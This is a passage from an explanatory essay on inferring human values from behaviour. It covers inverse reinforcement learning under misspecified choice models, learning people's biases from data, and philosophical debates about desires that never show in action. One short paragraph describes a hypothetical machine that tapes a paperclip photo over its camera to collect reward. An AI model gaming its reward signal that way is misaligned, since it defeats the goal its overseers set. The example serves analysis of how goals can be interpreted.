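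In their main example, a woman sets off towards a vegetarian café, passes near a doughnut shop and goes in. She could have reached another branch of the same shop sooner, so her route makes little sense whichever food she prefers. Temptation can explain the route. Suppose the café is worth 9 to her and a doughnut 4, and she divides each value by one plus the number of steps to the food. At the start, the café is six steps away and the nearer doughnut shop is three, so the café is worth 9/7, about 1.3, and the doughnut is worth 4/4, or 1, and she heads for the café. At the door of the second doughnut shop, with the café two steps further on, the doughnut is worth 4 and the café only 3.

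Evans and colleagues call this walker naive because she doesn't foresee that she will give in. A "sophisticated" walker with the same tastes knows her weakness and takes a longer route to the café to avoid the shop. An observer who assumed only random noise would have trouble explaining either walk.

The researchers then compared the program's inferences with people's. In one experiment, 120 people saw one of these walks after two earlier ones that suggested the walker preferred the café. They were told that she knew which restaurants were open. They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation. In another experiment, people without this background wrote their own explanations, 31 for the naive walk and 40 for the sophisticated one. They more often suggested that she had a false belief, such as not knowing about the nearer shop, or that she liked one branch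 better than the other. The program's three highest-scoring explanations matched theirs for both walks.

In the last experiment, 50 people saw three walks, two ending at the doughnut shop and one at the café. The program gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of the people agreed. That is weak support, because the people split 27 to 23 and the program's confidence is a different quantity from the share of people who hold a view. The comparison with a program that ignores temptation is more useful, because that program inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise.

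Like the study of the hungry student, these experiments test only whether the program's inferences about people match those that other people make. Evans and colleagues say that the field needs a better standard than human judgement.

### Which mismatches are harmless

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate asked a more general question: how far can a person depart from the assumed choice model before the observer goes wrong? Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write f for the observer's choice model and g for the way the person really chooses. Each turns a reward function into a policy. If her true reward function is R*, an observer with unlimited data finds some reward function R′ such that

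f(R′) = g(R*).

He can then check whether R′ has the same best policies as R* or, as a stricter test, whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

One of their theorems covers an observer who assumes noisy rationality. Let Q*(s,a) be the value of action a in state s if the person acts perfectly afterwards, and let π(a|s) be the probability that she takes it. Suppose she takes every action at least occasionally. Then the observer is guaranteed to find the right best policies if and only if, whatever her true rewards and in every state,

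argmax π(a|s) = argmax Q*(s,a),

where argmax means the action or actions with the highest value. In words, the thing she does most often must be the best thing she could do. Her mistakes don't need to follow the exponential formula or any other.

Random slips are fairly harmless as long as a person still chooses the best option most often. If Nora's best option is to give and she gives 73 times in 100, it doesn't matter for this purpose why she refused the other 27 times. A habit does harm when it makes the wrong action the most common one, as with the woman who always forgets to cancel free trials.

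Ranking all policies correctly is much harder. Skalse and Abate prove that the observer can be sure of doing so only if the person is noisily rational, though he can be wrong about how noisy she is. Suppose Nora can give 20 pounds, 5 pounds or nothing, and does so 60, 30 and 10 times in 100. From the logarithms of these frequencies, the observer infers values of 1.8, 1.1 and 0. He concludes that a certain gift of 5 pounds is better for her than a coin toss between 20 pounds and nothing, which is worth 0.9. If her true values are 1, 0.3 and 0, he is right that giving 20 pounds is her favourite option, but wrong about the coin toss, which is worth 0.5 to her against 0.3 for the certain gift.

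Skalse and Abate show that assuming people always choose perfectly isn't robust to any misspecification, even if the observer only wants to find the best policies. They place the maximum-entropy model between this assumption and the previous one in robustness. It allows for an unknown amount of noise, but it can describe people who often take a worse action because that action leaves more options open, so the guarantee about best policies doesn't carry over in the same simple form.

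### When a small error becomes a large one

The observer must also assume how patient the person is (the discount factor) and where her actions lead (the transition probabilities). In the 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate prove that if he gets either wrong, he is not guaranteed to identify even the best policies. They added that a nearly correct discount factor would presumably give nearly correct results, but left the question open.

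To study when small errors in the choice model cause large errors in the reward, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) measured how far apart two reward functions are by the ordinary distance between two lists of numbers. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) object that this distance can mislead. Rewards of 1 and 100 for giving are 99 apart but favour the same behaviour, while rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 are very close but favour opposite behaviour. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, which is usually false, and that many of the 2022 results require strong log-concavity. This condition means roughly that the fit gets worse steeply in every direction from the best reward, and Hong and colleagues didn't establish whether we should expect it to hold in practice.

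Skalse and Abate's measure of the difference between two reward functions is unaffected by scale and potential-based shaping. It is 0 if the two rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways. Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, the observer can't be guaranteed an error below 0.5, which they call very large. The theorem covers all the standard choice models and every environment in which actions make a difference. A similar theorem holds for wrong assumptions about where actions lead.

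Suppose Nora's true reward is 1 for giving and 0 for everything else. Her discount factor is 0.98, but the observer assumes 0.99. One reward function that fits her behaviour perfectly keeps the 1 for giving but adds 990 for saying "later" and −1,000 for the reminder that follows. With the observer's discount factor, saying "later" is worth 990 − 0.99 × 1,000 = 0, the same as under her true reward. With Nora's real discount factor, it is worth 990 − 0.98 × 1,000 = 10. A machine that used these rewards and then learned her real discount factor would calculate that putting her colleague off is ten times as good as giving.

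Nobody would believe that Nora values delay at 990 points and reminders at minus 1,000. The theorem concerns the worst case, and an observer who excludes such rewards in advance may do much better. Skalse and Abate accept this, but point out that the observer has to be sure he hasn't also excluded the true reward function.

They also prove that tiny errors in the recorded policy can cause very large errors in the inferred reward, for any choice model in which behaviour changes smoothly with rewards. If Nora gives 501 times in 1,000, noisy rationality implies that she prefers giving, but recording two of those gifts wrongly lowers the count to 499, which implies that she prefers keeping her money.

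This mistake is often minor, because a person who is almost indifferent loses little when someone misreads her. But Nora could produce the same choice frequencies if she cared a great deal and chose almost at random, and then the mistake would be serious.

### When biased people are easier to read

These theorems establish what an observer can guarantee, but not how badly he will usually do. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured this with simulated people, because nobody knows a real person's true reward function and so nobody can check an inference about it.

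Each simulated person used the standard calculation of how valuable each state is, with one part changed. An optimist, for example, multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(ω × the outcome's value) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, so good outcomes seem more likely than they are. Others were short-sighted, overestimated their control over events, or felt losses more than gains. Each faced 20 small random environments with 10 states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. The observer saw up to 30 steps and used Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about the reward function.

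Chan and colleagues found that an observer who knew a person's exact bias could learn more from that person than from a perfectly rational one. This was true at some strength of every kind of bias they tested, except the one about gains and losses. They had expected perfectly rational people to be the easiest to learn from.

An observer can sometimes learn more about what a person values from her mistakes than from rational behaviour. Suppose a distant reward is worth 4 and a nearby spot is worth either 1 or nothing. A rational person walks to the distant reward in both cases, so the observer learns nothing about the nearby spot. A short-sighted person stops at the nearby spot only if it is worth 1, so the observer can infer its value from whether she stops.

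The researchers found the same effect in a simulation of a car merging into traffic. The observer had to decide which of four sets of preferences the driver had. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, the observer gave the true set a typical probability of about 50%, calculated from the reported log loss. This fell to 44% with five steps and to 25% with seven, which is no better than guessing. The driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever her preferences, while the one who planned three tried to overtake by leaving the road if she cared enough about speed.

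An observer who wrongly assumes noisy rationality gets none of this benefit. Chan and colleagues found that he could do worse than if he had ignored the behaviour and kept his initial guess. For example, if a short-sighted person stops at the smaller, nearby reward because she can't plan as far as the large one, the observer concludes that the two rewards are nearly equal.

The observer often did better than this when he knew the kind of bias but not its strength. He did better even when he confused two kinds of short-sightedness, discounting the future steeply and planning only a few steps ahead. These results come from simulated people with one bias each, and the researchers acknowledge that real people have a mixture.

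### Learning the bias from data

A machine might learn the person's errors instead of relying on someone to describe them, but Armstrong and Mindermann proved that it can't do so from behaviour without any assumptions. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried two methods, each with a modest assumption. In the first, the machine is given the rewards for some tasks, learns from them how the person plans, and then infers the rewards in new tasks. In the second, it is given no rewards but starts from a model of a perfectly rational person and adjusts it to fit the person's behaviour. Both methods also assume that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks.

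The researchers simulated 12 kinds of people navigating 14-by-14 grids with rewards on seven squares. Six kinds chose consistently, and the other six were noisy versions of the first six. Each method had 8,000 demonstrations and used a neural network as its planner. For comparison, the researchers trained the same network to assume perfect rationality or noisy rationality. They then planned a route using the inferred rewards and measured what share of the maximum true reward it earned.

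| Simulated person | Assume perfect rationality | Assume noisy rationality | Learn the bias, some rewards known | Learn the bias, start from rationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 87% | 74% | 87% | 89% |
| Short-sighted | 83% | 77% | 81% | 83% |
| Noisy | 9% | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| Noisy and overconfident | 7% | 84% | 79% | 86% |
| Average of all 12 | 67% | 80% | 90% | 86% |

Learning the bias was better on average than assuming the wrong one. But the neural network planned imperfectly, which lowered scores more than Shah and colleagues had hoped. When they replaced it with an exact planner that assumed rationality, the score for a perfectly rational person rose to 98%. They conclude that the benefit of learning the bias was small compared with the loss from imperfect planning, and recommend combining data with what psychologists already know about human errors.

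The exact planner also scored at least 96% with four of the five consistent but biased people, and 88% with the short-sighted one. It scored 9% with the purely noisy person. Chan and colleagues found that ignoring a bias can be disastrous, but they used a different measure, the probability the observer gave to the exact reward function. In Shah and colleagues' grids, the observer could score well just by finding the best square, and most of the biased people eventually reached it.

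Shah and colleagues also tried the second method without starting from rationality. For the perfectly rational person, it then predicted 72% of moves on new grids, more than any other method, but acting on the rewards it inferred earned only 3% of the possible total. For the exact planner, the figures were 26% and 98%. Many squares had several equally good moves, which partly explains the 26%. Still, the method that predicted moves best was one of the worst for learning what the person wanted.

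Their assumption that people plan the same way throughout also fails for anyone who is still learning. In her first month at work, Nora might give to every collection because she hasn't yet discovered that colleagues often refuse. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches someone improve. They consider people whose average loss from not having followed the best policy shrinks towards zero, and people whose choices gradually become noisily rational. For each, they prove either that a method of inference comes with a guarantee or that no such guarantee is possible. The results are theoretical, and an observer who uses them still has to assume that Nora is getting better at pursuing what she wants, rather than changing what she wants.

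### When a model is good enough

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) argues that no choice model will ever be completely accurate, except perhaps in very narrow domains. The observer therefore needs to know which errors he can leave in the model, and that depends on how he will use the result.

If he only wants a machine to imitate Nora, the inferred rewards don't have to be hers, as long as they help the machine imitate her. If he wants to recommend the best action in situations where he has watched her choose, he mainly needs to know where her usual choice is a mistake. To weigh compromises for her, he also needs to know how often she makes each choice and how that frequency relates to her values.

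He can check his model by trying several plausible accounts of a person's errors and seeing whether they would change what he does. The woman with the free trials may forget to cancel 80% or 95% of the time, but she'll want a reminder in either case. If the model leaves open whether Nora is forgetful or a pushover, however, it isn't good enough for setting up a monthly donation, however well it predicts her gifts.

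Steinhardt and Evans suggest focusing on the predictions most closely tied to the reward function rather than on average accuracy. For Nora, that could mean giving less weight to the hundred occasions when a colleague asked her and more to the one afternoon when she found the charity's leaflet on her own.

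## Desires that never show in behaviour

The observer can learn what Nora wants from the afternoon she finds the leaflet only if her desires affect what she does with it. Every method so far has relied on a person's desires affecting her actions in some situation. If Nora had a desire that could never affect her actions, even a perfect model of her errors wouldn't help the observer find it.

We can state this worry as an argument:

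1. What a person values depends partly on a motivational state, such as a desire.
2. Two people could behave alike in every possible situation and still differ in that state.
3. Therefore, a complete record of what a person would do in every situation doesn't settle what she values.

Armstrong and Mindermann reached a similar conclusion for an observer who doesn't know the person's planner, but this argument applies even if he does. Suppose Nora has two desires, X and Y, and her planner p ignores Y, so that p(X,Y) = p(X,Y′) for any other desire Y′ she might have had instead. An observer who knew p exactly might be able to work out X from her policy, but he would learn nothing about Y.

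Most people would accept that values depend partly on motivational states, so the dispute is mainly about whether two people could behave the same way in every situation but want different things.

### Agents who want more than they show

In an online discussion of Christiano's easy problem, one reader imagined an agent with desires X and Y locked inside a second agent, a mindless shell. The shell lets X influence what it does and ignores Y. The reader thought people might be a little like this, with filters that stop them from acting on certain desires or even talking about them. Nora, for example, might want to help the charity's recipients but also envy her colleague and want his collection to fail, while something in her stops the envy from affecting anything she does or says.

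Another reader asked how we could tell such a desire from a pretence. A man who keeps saying that he longs to give up his job and work for a charity, but never applies for a post, may only like being thought of as that sort of person. But if he has the desire, it shows in his behaviour, because he talks about it. For Nora's envy to be completely hidden, her filter has to block speech too, and then nobody will have any reason to suspect her of envy or of pretending.

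In a more famous case, Putnam (1965), in *Brains and Behavior*, imagined a community of "super-spartans" who have trained themselves never to wince, scream or sweat when hurt. They feel pain and dislike it as much as we do, and if asked, they admit this in a pleasant voice. After millions of years, their children are born sharing these ideals. Putnam then imagined an "X-world" whose inhabitants also pretend not to know what the word "pain" means. One of them may be thinking that he'll scream if the pain lasts another minute, and that screaming would disgrace his family.

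The X-worlder wants to scream and never does, but he might in some possible situation. Putnam describes what would happen if we talked a super-spartan out of his ideals: he would start to show pain like anyone else, and would report that it was no worse than the pain he used to hide. A creature that felt no pain would have no pain to start showing. So a record of what each creature would do in every situation, including after a change of ideals, would tell the two apart. Putnam's example works well for his purpose, which was to show that no statement about someone's behaviour follows from the statement that he is in pain, but it doesn't quite supply two agents who would behave alike in every situation.

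Galen Strawson's weather watchers (1994) come closer. *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018) quotes a passage describing them as intelligent creatures, rooted to the ground and deeply interested in the local weather. They have thoughts, emotions and desires, but they can't behave in any way and aren't even disposed to. If one of them longs for rain and its neighbour longs for sunshine, they still behave alike in every situation, because neither ever does anything.

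We might object that the first watcher does have a disposition, since it would walk to wherever it was raining if it had legs. Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, sets out Strawson's answer that the conditions that trigger a disposition can't include turning the thing into an agent. Otherwise, a heap of the chemicals that make up Milligan's body would be disposed to applaud at the end of a Wagner opera, since it would applaud if someone first arranged it into Milligan.

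Strawson's limit is clearly right about the heap, but it is harder to apply to the watchers, who already think and want things. Milligan says that a paralysed man is still an agent with dispositions to act, which is part of what makes paralysis frustrating. Strawson has to say that the watchers, unlike the paralysed man, are not yet agents, and that giving them legs would make them agents. Someone who thinks that wanting rain already includes being ready to go and find it won't accept this description.

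Milligan's own examples are closer to ordinary life. People want the past to have gone differently, or want the sun to shine on some date in the distant future, and nothing they do could help. To show that such desires can be more than idle fancies, Milligan describes a man whose friend has written a paper claiming that a strange substance on a distant planet is water. The man doesn't care about the planet, but he cares a great deal about his friend, so he really wants the substance to be water. He can do nothing about it and has no reason to pace the room in frustration.

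The man's desire is quite easy to discover, though, because he would tell his friend that he hoped the paper was right, and an observer could record that. Most desires of this kind are hidden only from an observer who doesn't count speech as behaviour.

Other cases involve feelings that have no effect on action. Suppose two women give on exactly the same occasions and would describe their feelings in exactly the same words, but one feels warmth towards the recipients and the other feels nothing. In *Mental Reality*, Strawson imagines a creature that sorts circles from squares by the light they reflect, as we do, but has no visual experience. If that is possible, perhaps a person can also give without caring. Anyone who thinks that feeling something for people is part of caring about them will say that the two women have different values.

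### How deeply a desire can hide

A desire that doesn't show in the behaviour observed so far may show in other situations. Nora's colleague has always asked her in the office, where she is careful, and he might learn about her envy if he heard her talking to her sister. The super-spartans' wish to scream would also show if someone changed their minds about screaming. Most desires that people keep to themselves are probably like this. To learn about them, an observer needs to see behaviour in more situations, which may be hard to arrange, but doesn't need a different kind of evidence.

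The shell's behaviour can't reveal desire Y in any situation, because that behaviour never depends on Y. But a shell containing Y still differs physically from one containing something else, and an observer who inspected the mechanism might find the difference.

Putnam argued that inspecting X-worlders' brains could settle what they feel. He first supposed that human brains produce a characteristic electrical spike whenever people are in pain, and that we find the same spikes in X-worlders. A sceptic can reply that we have only checked the link between spikes and pain in ordinary humans. He then supposed that we discover a new kind of human brain wave and learn to decode it into English sentences that match what people are thinking. If X-worlders' waves also decode into coherent complaints of pain, this could hardly be chance. Similarly, we know from lines in the spectrum of sunlight that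 there is cadmium in the sun, although nobody has ever heated cadmium there to check that it produces the same lines.

He admitted that the evidence could mislead us. If we later found a second kind of wave, coming only from X-worlders, that decoded into gloating about how well they were fooling us with the first kind, we'd have to doubt our original conclusion. But we would discover this by inspecting the X-worlders more closely, which is how scientists normally discover their mistakes.

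The line between these two ways of being hidden depends on what counts as a situation. If "every possible situation" includes one in which a surgeon removes the shell's filter, Y would show after the operation, so it wouldn't be hidden from all possible behaviour. The observer who gave people false memories had the same problem, because some of his experiments changed the person he was trying to learn about. It seems reasonable to count anything that reaches a person through her senses, including a good argument, as a situation, and surgery as inspecting or altering the mechanism.

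Even a complete physical description of a person could fail to reveal a desire. If the two women who give on the same occasions were alike down to the last atom, but only one of them felt anything, their identical brains would still respond identically to new situations. They would also give the same answers to questions and look the same on a scan. If such a pair is possible, no observer could tell which woman has the feelings.

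### What makes a state a desire

Whether these are cases of hidden desire depends on what a desire is. On the simplest theory that ties desire to action, wanting something is just being disposed to bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) explains that this theory fails because it implies that a woman with a stutter wants to stutter. Many philosophers therefore say that to want something is to be disposed to do whatever you *believe* will bring it about. On this view, Nora wants to help the recipients if she is disposed to give when she thinks giving will help them, to sign a petition when she thinks that will help, and so on.

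On this theory, the weather watchers want nothing. Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker accept that result, according to *On Desire 2018. Part 19*. They say a person can desire something only if there is at least one kind of action she hasn't dismissed as useless for bringing it about. They add that nobody can desire what she thinks is already the case, because there would be nothing left for her to do.

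The addition leads to strange results. In an example from Graham Forbes, a woman who wants God to exist starts out doubtful, comes to believe, and later loses her faith. Döring and Eker would have to say that her desire disappeared when she came to believe and returned when she lost her faith. It is more natural to think that she wanted God to exist all along. *On Desire 2018. Part 19* compares her desire to a magnetic field, which remains when a compass breaks.

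The post nevertheless agrees with Döring and Eker that we'd never have a reason to attribute desires to weather watchers, since we attribute desires to explain actions. This is a good point about evidence, but it doesn't follow that a watcher who longs for rain is mistaken about itself.

Action theorists also have difficulty with desires that no action could satisfy. A man might want a committee to decide in his favour regardless of what he does. Some theorists call this a wish rather than a desire. Others say he is disposed to act, but that sensible people rarely act on such dispositions. Calling it a wish avoids the difficulty, but someone trying to help him may care about his wishes as well as his desires.

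Strawson defines desire by pleasure and displeasure rather than action, so a weather watcher who would be pleased by rain and unhappy without it wants rain. He thinks real people could be in a similar position if a brain injury took away all their dispositions to act but left their feelings intact. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, agrees that the weather watchers are a counterexample to the theory that wanting is a disposition to act, but thinks Strawson gives little argument for putting pleasure in its place. Another objection is that pleasure seems to be an effect of getting what we want, in which case it can't be the wanting itself.

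Some philosophers say that to want something is to believe that it is good, or for it to appear good to you. This makes it hard to explain how rats can want to get away from cats, since rats don't seem to have any idea of goodness. T. M. Scanlon describes a kind of desire in which the thought of something keeps coming back to a person in a favourable light. Timothy Schroeder identifies desires with whatever drives a form of unconscious learning from reward. On his theory, a creature that could neither move nor feel might still want things, an idea the Stanford Encyclopedia says will strike most people as outlandish.

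If any of these rival theories is right, two agents could behave alike in every situation yet want different things, because feelings, thoughts and even learning could in principle differ without affecting action. But these differences normally do affect action. If Nora's thoughts keep returning to the charity, she will probably read an article about it or bring it up at lunch. So the theories give reason to think completely hidden desires are possible, but not that people have many of them.

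One version of the action theory also gives us a reason to call Y a desire, rather than some other state inside the agent. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau say that a desire is a state whose function is to produce action, whether or not it succeeds. A heart's function is to pump blood even when a blocked valve prevents it from doing so, and Y's function could be to guide action even though the shell always blocks it.

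### Behaviourists and functionalists

The logical behaviourists, philosophers influential from about 1930, claimed that any statement about a mind can be translated into statements about what someone does or would do. If they were right, two people who would behave alike in every situation would want the same things. They therefore rejected the second premise.

Putnam replied with an analogy from medicine. When scientists discovered that a virus causes polio, doctors said that some patients with all the symptoms had never had the disease. "Polio" had always meant whatever disease normally produces those symptoms, so the doctors weren't changing the word's meaning. A cause can sometimes occur without its usual effects, or the effects without their usual cause. Putnam thought that pain is related to wincing in the same way. We can also say that wanting is what normally causes people to try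 to get things, and that it could occur in someone who never tries.

Putnam's brain waves are meant to show that we could tell an X-worlder in pain from one who has never felt any, though not by watching how they behave. They address a possible behaviourist objection that the case is untestable, and therefore empty, because nobody could tell the two apart.

One can tie desire to action without accepting the behaviourists' conclusion. If wanting something means being disposed to do what you *believe* will bring it about, two people with different beliefs can have different desires but the same overall dispositions, as in the two readings of Nora's bets on the charity's target.

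Functionalists accept that two people could behave alike and want different things. They define a mental state by its place in a whole system, including what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with the person's other states. *Desire* (Pettit, 1998) describes an account of this kind, which defines desire by how it combines with belief to produce action, rather than by any particular feeling. Putnam suggested a similar view in a note, where he wrote that we can't tell how a creature that prefers A to B will behave unless we also know its other preferences and its beliefs.

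A functionalist can agree that Y would never show in the shell's behaviour, but she thinks someone who understood the whole mechanism could detect it. On her view, two atom-for-atom identical women would process everything in the same way and so would want the same things, even if their experiences differed.

*Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* challenges this position by arguing that functionalist claims turn out to be claims about how a person is disposed to respond to inputs, which is all that behaviourists wanted. The shell looks like a counterexample, because its responses to every input would stay the same if we replaced Y with something else. A defender of the argument could say that the agent inside is still disposed to pursue Y if the shell ever let it. That may be so, but this is a disposition of one part of the system, and an observer who can only watch the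 system from outside will never see it.

Inspecting an agent's internal mechanism doesn't automatically tell us what the agent wants. Petersen discusses an old philosophical example in which a frog sees a small dark patch move past, sticks out its tongue and swallows a metal ball. We could know everything about the signals in the frog's brain and still not know whether it took the ball for a fly, an insect, food, or just a small dark flying thing. In the last case the frog made no mistake, since that is what the ball was.

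Petersen raises the same problem for goals. A machine that is rewarded when its camera shows large piles of paperclips might learn to tape a photograph of paperclips over the lens. Engineers could trace every signal in the machine and still not know whether it wanted paperclips and fooled itself, or wanted pictures of paperclips and got them.

Following Dennett, he thinks such questions have better answers for more sophisticated systems. If the frog's tongue came out only when the dark patch was also warm, we could rule out that it was after anything small and dark. If the frog moved to another pond whenever someone threw it too many metal balls, we'd have good reason to say it was after flies. Dennett doubts there is any fact about what the simple frog has in mind, and this doesn't trouble him.

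This is fairly reassuring about Nora, because people are far more sophisticated than frogs. Suppose the observer wants to know whether she wants the recipients to be well or only wants to believe that they are. If she pays extra for an honest report on the charity when a flattering one is free, she probably wants them to be well. But her choice of report is behaviour, and it helps him interpret what is in her head. So even if functionalism is true, he can't replace watching Nora with inspecting what is in her head. He will need some of both, along with assumptions about which signals stand for what.

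### Interpreters and patterns

The philosophers David Lewis and Donald Davidson approached the question from the interpreter's side. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), Lewis supposed that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, and asked how those facts determine what Karl believes, wants and means by his words. He answered with a set of constraints, including that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does and should be reasonable for someone with his history.

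Armstrong and Mindermann counted rough rationality among the normative assumptions that an observer has to add. For Lewis, part of having a set of desires is being roughly rational in light of them. On his view, the claim that Kasparov secretly wants to lose every game is a bad interpretation of him, not a possibility we have failed to rule out, because wanting to win is nothing more than having that desire under the best interpretation.

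Because Lewis starts from all the physical facts, he can allow that Karl's brain matters as well as his behaviour. He denies only that someone could have a desire that no physical facts would reveal. Davidson went further, holding that there is nothing more to a speaker's meanings and beliefs than a fully informed interpreter could learn. He treated desires in a similar way. His interpreter works from what people say and do in their surroundings, so he could hardly allow that two people who would always behave alike might want different things.

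Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) explains how a desire could be real without being a separate thing inside the head. He argued that a pattern is real if it lets us describe data more briefly than by listing every item. Suppose Nora responds to 100 requests. "She gives when someone asks her in person" is much shorter than a list of her responses, even if it is wrong five times. "She gives when someone asks her in person, unless she is late for her train" is longer but wrong only twice. Both describe real patterns in what she does, and Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about which is true.

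On this view, a desire that never affected behaviour would form no pattern in it, so we'd have no grounds for calling the desire real. That is natural to say about the frog, but much harder to accept about the X-worlder who is silently trying not to scream. He knows he wants to scream without having to look for a short description of his own behaviour.

If the readings of Nora as forgetful and as a pushover fit everything she would ever do equally well, and her brain doesn't favour either one, interpretivists must say that neither is right. A friend deciding whether to set up a monthly donation for her would find that hard to believe. But such perfect ties are probably rare, because a person who forgets about charity and a person who can't refuse anyone will usually say different things about it afterwards.

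### The same dispute in economics

Since Samuelson's time, economists have argued about whether preferences are anything more than patterns in choices. In 2008 Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended what they called "mindless economics". Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, attribute three claims to them: that economists should test their theories only against people's choices, that two theories which imply the same choices are the same theory, and that an economic theory should represent choices, ideally by treating people as maximising something.

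The second claim contradicts the premise that people could behave alike but want different things, at least as far as economics is concerned. Two economists who agreed about every choice Nora could make would hold the same theory, even if one said she gives out of kindness and the other said she gives out of vanity.

Dietrich and List compare Gul and Pesendorfer's claims to those that psychologists and philosophers made in the first half of the twentieth century and later gave up. They see no reason for a science to decide in advance what will count as evidence. Physicists once thought some particles were purely theoretical and later found ways to detect them. Economists could likewise learn from what people say as well as what they buy.

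Dietrich and List argue that even if choices were the only evidence for economic theories, the theories could still be about more than choices. Archaeologists use pots and pans as evidence about how people lived, and palaeontologists use fossils as evidence about extinct animals. In the same way, Nora's donations could be evidence about her state of mind.

These comparisons are persuasive against the claim that preferences *must* be patterns in choices. They don't show that any particular preference lies behind Nora's choices, just as a pot doesn't prove a particular theory about the people who used it. Dietrich and List agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that replacing preferences with brain processes would be the wrong level of explanation for economists, but they think one can study minds without reducing them to neurons.

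The philosopher Daniel Hausman also takes preferences to be mental states, and emphasises that they lead to choices only together with beliefs. If Nora is mistaken about what the charity does, she thought she was choosing something else, so an economist who refuses to mention beliefs can't say what she chose.

*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) accepts part of this criticism. Thoma agrees that economists have to refer to some mental states when they describe the options a person is choosing between, as in the case of Nora and the last apple. But she argues that economists need mental states only to identify the options, and that once they have described the options in the person's terms, they can still treat a preference between them as a matter of how the person chooses.

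Another complaint is that patterns in choices can't explain choices. If "Nora prefers giving" only means that she tends to give, it seems empty to say that she gave because she prefers giving. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that this complaint relies on a view of explanation that economists should reject. On her view, scientists can explain things by unifying them. With a single ranking that covers Nora's donations, shopping and savings, we could learn something about each that we couldn't learn by studying it alone, even if the ranking didn't cause anything.

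This defence works best for economists who want to predict how thousands of people will respond to a new tax and don't need to know why each person responds that way. It gives much less support to someone trying to work out from Nora's choices what would be good for her. Thoma and Vredenburgh can define "preference" as a pattern in choices if that helps economists, but the definition wouldn't settle whether Nora also has desires that her choices don't reflect. Gul and Pesendorfer are at least consistent, since they are also sceptical of most attempts by economists to say what would make people better off.

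### What is left of the objection

If the objection is only that Nora may have desires nobody has noticed yet, it is true but doesn't threaten value learning, because the observer can keep watching. If the objection is that two physically identical people could want different things, it may be true, but it is no reason to distrust behaviour in particular, because it applies to every method of finding out what people want. Brain scans would be no better than watching, and Nora's sister would have no better idea what Nora wants than a stranger has.

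The objection is strongest when it concerns desires that affect the mechanism but not the behaviour. Only someone who identifies desires with dispositions or patterns in behaviour can deny that such desires are possible. This view awkwardly implies that an X-worlder who never cracked wouldn't mind being burnt. So even a complete record of what someone would do doesn't *logically* determine what she wants.

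Real people are rarely good enough at hiding things to be like the shell. A filter in Nora would have to block every gift, remark, hesitation and change of subject that could reveal her envy, in every situation she could ever be in, including a conversation with someone who had persuaded her that envy is nothing to be ashamed of. The cases show that perfect concealment is possible, but they give no reason to think it is common. An observer would probably make far worse mistakes by misreading Nora's ordinary errors than by ignoring the possibility of perfect concealment.

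A desire that could never affect action can still matter to someone who wants to help. A surgeon operating on an X-worlder has a good reason to offer him an anaesthetic if she thinks there is even a small chance that he feels pain, although he will behave in exactly the same way without it. If the anaesthetic takes 1 unit of effort and would prevent pain as bad as 50 units of effort, offering it is worthwhile when the chance that he feels pain is more than 2%. If he does feel pain, his desire for it to stop matters because of how he feels.

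The surgeon can reason like this only because she knows something about bodies and burns. She has no such knowledge about a desire that no physical fact could reveal. A weather watcher might have a hidden wish for rain or a hidden wish for sunshine, and she has no reason to think either more likely. The two possibilities cancel out, so she should decide what to do on other grounds.

A desire that has no effect on what a person does might also have no effect on how she feels, what she thinks about or what she learns. If Y were like that, nobody would be disappointed if it went unsatisfied, not even the agent inside the shell. On the theory that a desire is a state whose function is to produce action, Y would still count as a desire, but it is hard to see how a helper would benefit anyone by satisfying it.

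Nora's envy is a harder case, because she may feel it keenly. A friend who discovered it could make her happier for an afternoon by arranging for her colleague's collection to fail. She might be horrified if she found out, since she has spent years keeping the envy from affecting anyone.

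## Different motives behind the same act

Nora's envy never affects what she does, but most of her motives do. An observer may still be unable to tell which motive led her to give a particular gift, because several would have led her to give it.

Kant thought that people can't be certain even of their own motives. His *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), better known as the *Groundwork*, distinguishes doing what duty requires from doing it *because* duty requires it. A shopkeeper who charges a child the same price as everyone else does the right thing, but he may only be protecting his business. Kant claims that experience can never show with complete certainty that someone acted from duty alone. Even if we search ourselves carefully and find no motive but duty strong enough to explain a great sacrifice, the real cause may have been a hidden impulse of self-love.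 He adds that people like to credit themselves with nobler motives than they have.

Kant may well be right that we can't be completely certain of the motive behind an act, but an observer often needs only evidence that makes one motive more likely than another.

### Sympathy and commitment

People can care about others in more than one way. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, distinguishes sympathy from commitment. If hearing about torture makes you feel sick and you try to stop it, you act from sympathy, because the victims' suffering lowers your own welfare. If it doesn't make you feel worse off but you try to stop it because you think it is wrong, you act from commitment. Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, identify narrow self-interest as the third type of motivation in Sen's argument.

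Nora gives from sympathy if the thought of sick children upsets her and giving makes her feel better. She gives from commitment if she would be happier keeping the money but thinks she ought to help. Sen considers sympathy egoistic in an important sense, since a sympathetic person gains when others do well. A person acting from commitment may choose something that leaves her worse off than another option would.

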